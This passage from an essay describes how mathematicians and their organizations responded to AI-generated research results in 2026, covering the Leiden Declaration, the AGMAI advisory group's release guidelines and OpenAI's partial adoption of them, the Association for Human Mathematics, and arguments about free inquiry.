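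The 16 authors start from what they value in mathematics. A proof should give both certainty and an understanding of why something is true. Named authors should take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Anyone should be able, in principle, to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment, and mathematicians should decide for themselves which questions matter. The authors argue that AI threatens all of this, especially for students and people early in their careers. Their main recommendations are:

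- **For mathematicians:** disclose the use of AI, take full responsibility for correctness and citations, and search for sources that a model may have failed to credit. Credit belongs to people and not to automated systems. Mathematicians should also consider whether to use a given tool at all.
- **For mathematical organizations and funders:** insist on peer-reviewed publication, write rules for AI in papers and reviews, provide legal help to researchers who deal with companies, and support public laboratories that are independent of industry.
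- **For governments:** regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing, protect authors' rights, and consult experts instead of relying on press releases.
- **For AI companies:** when collaborating with mathematicians, meet the standards that mathematicians expect of one another, and let employees and contributors speak openly about company policy.

The authors asked little of companies because, they acknowledged, mathematicians have a recognized role in universities and public policy but not in corporate decisions.

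The declaration did not call for a ban on AI, but its writers were already worried about OpenAI. In an article reproduced by Silicon Reckoner, Ochigame said the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, announced 13 days before the declaration, raised concerns about closed access, missing attribution and secrecy about methods.

The International Mathematical Union's endorsement gave the text unusual weight because the union is the worldwide federation of national mathematical organizations and awards the Fields Medal. Its vice president, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that human judgment, fair and transparent practices and shared values must guide the future of research. Its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect "every colleague to agree with every sentence". The union cannot force companies or mathematicians to follow the recommendations, but journals and national societies that want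 to write rules can now cite a text that the union supports.

The declaration appealed to people who want more computing in mathematics as well as to those who want less. Two of its later endorsers work on computer-assisted mathematics. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University endorsed it in July and described its recommendations as "intentionally modest". The Mathlib Initiative, which supports the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, followed in September. The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society also endorsed it.

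In *The Leiden Declaration*, a Substack post, profbachman praised much of the declaration but objected that its recommendations are "more concerned with preserving the culture of mathematics than its values". The demand for peer-reviewed publication is a fair example, because mathematicians value having somebody competent check a proof, and a journal is only one way to arrange that.

The Leiden recommendations would have allowed a contest like the Mathathon under certain conditions. Teams would have met most of these by disclosing their use of AI, searching for earlier sources, taking responsibility for their proofs and submitting them to journals. The sponsorships would have been harder to justify, because the Leiden declaration advises mathematicians to enter only partnerships that respect its values. The letter's signatories were stricter, asking the students to give up the contest rather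 than improve it.

### The Advisory Group and its first advice

OpenAI prompted the creation of AGMAI but does not run it. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 21, explains that OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they formed an independent group instead and invited others. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it, and the members are unpaid:

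- François Charles, École normale supérieure, Paris
- Camillo De Lellis, Institute for Advanced Study and Gran Sasso Science Institute
- Timothy Gowers, Collège de France and Cambridge
- Martin Hairer, EPFL and Imperial College London
- Nikhil Srivastava, Berkeley
- Ulrike Tillmann, Oxford
- Ravi Vakil, Stanford
- Edward Witten, Institute for Advanced Study
- Melanie Matchett Wood, Harvard

Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the group offers advice to any AI company that wants it (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026). The group's immediate task was to advise OpenAI on releasing many results that an internal model had already produced.

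AGMAI's members asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published their first advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29. It opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, meaning models that other scientists cannot use. The rest covers what companies should do if they continue.

The advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. A mathematician who fully understands a result should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it, the company must use its models to make the proof as readable as they can, and then support the people who work out what it means. Mathematicians, not the company, should direct that work.

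On October 6, a week after the group gave its advice, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and wrote that it had drawn on that advice.

| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did or promised |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined, calling it important to continue |
| Search the literature for related ideas and write readable papers before release | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
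| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, while exploring alternatives |
| For each result, give the model, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing use |
| Supply formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied many and promised more |
| Say how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted |
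| Pay for work on human understanding, with existing nonprofits choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

OpenAI followed the advice most readily where doing so was easy, as with publishing statistics on attempts. Rewriting hundreds of papers would have delayed the release, and ending tests of internal models on mathematics would have meant giving up the research itself. OpenAI argued that it needed these tests to develop tools for scientists and was working to release the model.

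The group wanted companies to stop producing such results, but also wanted any significant results to come out "as soon as possible". OpenAI already had many of its results before there was any advice. Publishing those was consistent with the second wish, although publishing them in such poor condition was not.

The 600 replies are a useful sample of opinion, but they aren't representative because people chose whether to answer. AGMAI reported that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, which may be less than a majority.

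### The Association for Human Mathematics

The founders of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) want mathematicians to keep their distance from AI companies. The founding announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), promised to protect mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies" and set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policy, among other subjects.

AHM's *Members* page lists two commitments that everyone who joins makes publicly. Members agree not to give commercial AI companies technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity, and not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI models, including referee reports and lecture notes. They can also join the "AI-free caucus", whose members agree not to use AI models in research, even to explore examples or think of questions.

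By October 21 AHM had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). So about a third of the members had kept the option of using AI in their own research. They may object mainly to the companies or to AI-written papers, not to every use of AI.

Membership is open to mathematical researchers from graduate students upward, so the undergraduates who organized the Mathathon could not join. Undergraduates at other universities were likewise unable to sign the letter.

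AHM's founders also had aims well outside mathematics. AHM cites the AI industry's environmental, social and economic effects as reasons not to be complicit in it. The Leiden text similarly mentions warfare, mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy. The letter's five concerns, by contrast, are all about mathematics and the contest's participants. Someone who joined AHM because of data centers' energy use would still have had a reason to avoid the Mathathon even if it had been run perfectly.

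The day after OpenAI's October release, AHM's communications group urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". AHM's *Statements* (2026) calls the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not of scholarship, and accuses OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's position by testing advanced problems on internal models.

AHM was right that AGMAI had asked companies to stop and that OpenAI intended to continue. But "central premise" is an overstatement, because AGMAI wrote nearly all of its advice on the assumption that the testing would continue. AHM also wrote that OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI, but OpenAI had written only that it consulted the group and drew on its advice. Still, OpenAI gained some respectability by mentioning the group, and Hairer had warned that AI companies would try to use its advice for publicity.

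Cooperation with OpenAI continued after the appeal, and later in October outside experts agreed to work on three more of the company's results. AHM may have persuaded other mathematicians to leave or to decline offers, but such decisions are seldom public.

### Shared names and shared arguments

Peter Scholze signed both the letter and the medalists' declaration, and had also endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. In a personal statement quoted by The Next Web, he said that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text. Terence Tao uses AI far more but supported the same norms. He endorsed the Leiden Declaration "wholeheartedly", in a comment quoted in an online discussion of it, then helped write the medalists' declaration and mediated in the dispute over the Mathathon.

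AGMAI also has links to the earlier texts. Tillmann had written the IMU's endorsement, and Hairer was one of the 25 medalists behind the declaration. Gowers joined AGMAI even though he had declined to sign the declaration.

In August, Michael Harris, one of the 16 Leiden authors, reported in Silicon Reckoner on posts by Tasmin Chu, who went on to draft the September letter. Harris and Chu evidently had common concerns, but this doesn't show that either contributed to the other's text.

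The protests overlap more in their arguments than in the people involved. The complaint that companies use mathematics as advertising appears in the Leiden text from June, in the letter, on AHM's website and in AGMAI's advice. The Leiden text says that press releases and blog posts put results before the public "on market timelines", before mathematicians can evaluate them. The letter makes a very similar complaint about peer review.

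The letter may not have been influenced by the Leiden text. In the summer of 2026 everyone involved was watching the same announcements by the same few companies, and they could easily have reached the same complaint independently.

AHM's commitments also closely resemble the three prescriptions Chu gave mathematicians in August. This again shows a shared outlook, but does not establish that Chu helped found AHM.

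### Whether the letter influenced what came next

The medalists published their declaration a day after the letter, but it doesn't seem to have started as a response. According to Tao, the text came out of a week of discussions, which must have begun several days before the letter was public. Scholze had signed the letter by the time the declaration appeared, so at least one medalist knew about it and could have mentioned it to the others.

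The medalists don't seem to have borrowed much from the letter either, since they repeated neither the charge of research misconduct nor the doubts about AI's abilities. Howlett linked their declaration to the race between AI companies and to the Navier–Stokes announcement, without mentioning the letter. The letter may have added to the sense of urgency, but there is no direct evidence that it changed the declaration's text.

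Howlett also reported that AHM was under way before the Navier–Stokes news of September 8. It therefore began before the letter appeared on Proofs and Prompts, though it may have gained members from the publicity around the letter.

Hairer, a member of AGMAI, wrote that its original impetus was OpenAI's response to the medalists' declaration, and he did not mention the letter. OpenAI gave a different but compatible reason, saying that the pace of its model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to inform and prepare the field.

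The best evidence that the letter had some influence is OpenAI's reaction to it. When the company withdrew from the Mathathon, Dan Roberts wrote that it wanted to talk more with mathematicians. Eleven days later, AGMAI announced itself. The letter may have helped persuade OpenAI to seek advice, but the company was already in contact with leading mathematicians. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some of them met at OpenAI's offices in early August to discuss what would be left for human experts to do. At most, the letter was one of several pressures that led to AGMAI.

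### Advising, bargaining or refusing

The protesters disagree most about how to deal with the companies. Hairer thought that mathematicians could hardly complain about bad releases if they refused to explain how to release results properly. He also feared that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". He thought it would be hypocritical to turn down the first real chance to talk after signing a declaration that called for urgent action.

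In a reply to Hairer's post, the mathematician Jerome Buzzi doubted that advice would help. He wrote that AI companies could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards if they had been "interested in the slightest", and that mathematicians would do better to organize themselves.

OpenAI's October response partly supports each of them, since the company followed the easier advice but rejected the group's first request. It seems that advice can improve how a company publishes results but can't determine what it works on.

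AHM's first commitment bars its members from advising commercial AI companies. AGMAI exists to give such advice, although its members are unpaid, so a mathematician could hardly belong to both groups. Yet AHM relied on AGMAI's advice when it criticized OpenAI, and Tao published both groups' statements on his blog, including the October protest, a guest post by AHM (2026). People who refuse to deal with the companies can still use AGMAI's work as a public standard to hold the companies to.

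Bargaining lies between advising and refusing. Chu pointed out in August that mathematicians can withhold the work of checking and explaining the companies' results. A large enough group could offer that work in return for access to models, better papers or control over research money. The threat to withhold it would be credible only if many of the relevant experts joined in, and AHM's thousand members are spread across many fields. Formal proofs also weaken the threat, because a company that can have a computer check a theorem needs fewer human referees, though it would still need people to explain why the result matters.

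A milder kind of bargaining has more institutional support. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the recommendations of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met on October 22 and 23. They called for sustained partnerships with companies, "guided by the mathematics community" and centered on people, particularly trainees. They also wanted universities to change what they reward and to put students and early-career mathematicians first. The participants therefore accepted much of the protesters' diagnosis but recommended the opposite of AHM's remedy. Industry's presence may have made partnership look more attractive to them than it would to AHM's members.

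Many mathematicians probably fit none of these positions exactly. Lozano-Robledo (2026), for example, describes the race between AI companies as a publicity stunt in *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”*, and had asked colleagues not to be complicit in it. But he argues that mathematicians must learn to live with the technology, and that pretending otherwise leaves them less prepared. He was answering a PhD student who no longer recognized the subject, and he feared that a generation of students would leave. He also writes that no person or group, including Tao, speaks for mathematicians as a whole.

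### The case for free inquiry

Thomas Sinclair of Purdue University questions the assumption, shared by most of the protesters, that professional mathematicians should decide how people use AI in mathematics. Sinclair starts from the claim that free inquiry is good in itself. A person may think about a question for ten minutes, try a silly example or ask a machine what happens, without showing talent or promising a discovery. Beginners have this freedom as much as experts do, partly because people often become competent by using it.

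Sinclair argues that experts can judge a proof wrong or a project unpromising, and that other people have good reason to listen. But this does not entitle experts to decide who may try. Sinclair adds that a long list of distinguished names does not turn "advice into jurisdiction".

Sinclair also distinguishes the values of mathematics, such as honesty, doubt and independent verification, from the institutions that currently serve them. In Sinclair's view, peer review, credentials and professional recognition deserve protection only as far as they still serve those values. This is close to profbachman's complaint about the Leiden Declaration. Sinclair would not be entirely sorry to see the end of "competitive mathematics", in which a paper has to both advance knowledge and establish its author's status.

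This argument counts against some protests more than others. AHM's members restrict only themselves when they give up AI, so a free inquirer has no reason to object. That would change if AHM persuaded journals or hiring committees to penalize people who use AI. The Leiden rules on disclosure and citation are also compatible with Sinclair's view, because they govern how people present results, not which questions they may explore.

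The argument is most damaging to the letter's warning about students' reputations. Sinclair describes how people whose careers depend on the approval of established figures learn to avoid certain experiments even if nobody forbids them. An undergraduate who reads that a weekend with AI could hurt a future career is in that position. The signatories may have meant the warning kindly, but it could have discouraged students from trying AI even in ways the signatories would have accepted.

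However, Sinclair sets a limit that supports the letter's complaint about checking. Nobody has to accept a mathematical claim without adequate evidence or spend a month untangling a stranger's manuscript. So students may ask a model anything they like, but they may not expect experts to check the answers. The same limit applies to a company, which can produce far more manuscripts than any student.

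The protesters' best reply is that the freedom to inquire depends on conditions that individuals cannot maintain alone. A student needs teachers, readable books and a reasonable chance of a job, and universities pay for these partly because mathematicians produce results that other people can understand and trust. If AI companies weaken that system, students may be free to explore mathematics but have few people to teach them. Sinclair also wants to defend the conditions under which people can think, but denies that this gives professionals the right to decide who may do so. That position is compatible with AGMAI's demand that companies publish readable proofs and pay for work on understanding them, but it is much harder to reconcile with asking students to abandon a contest because they might use AI badly.
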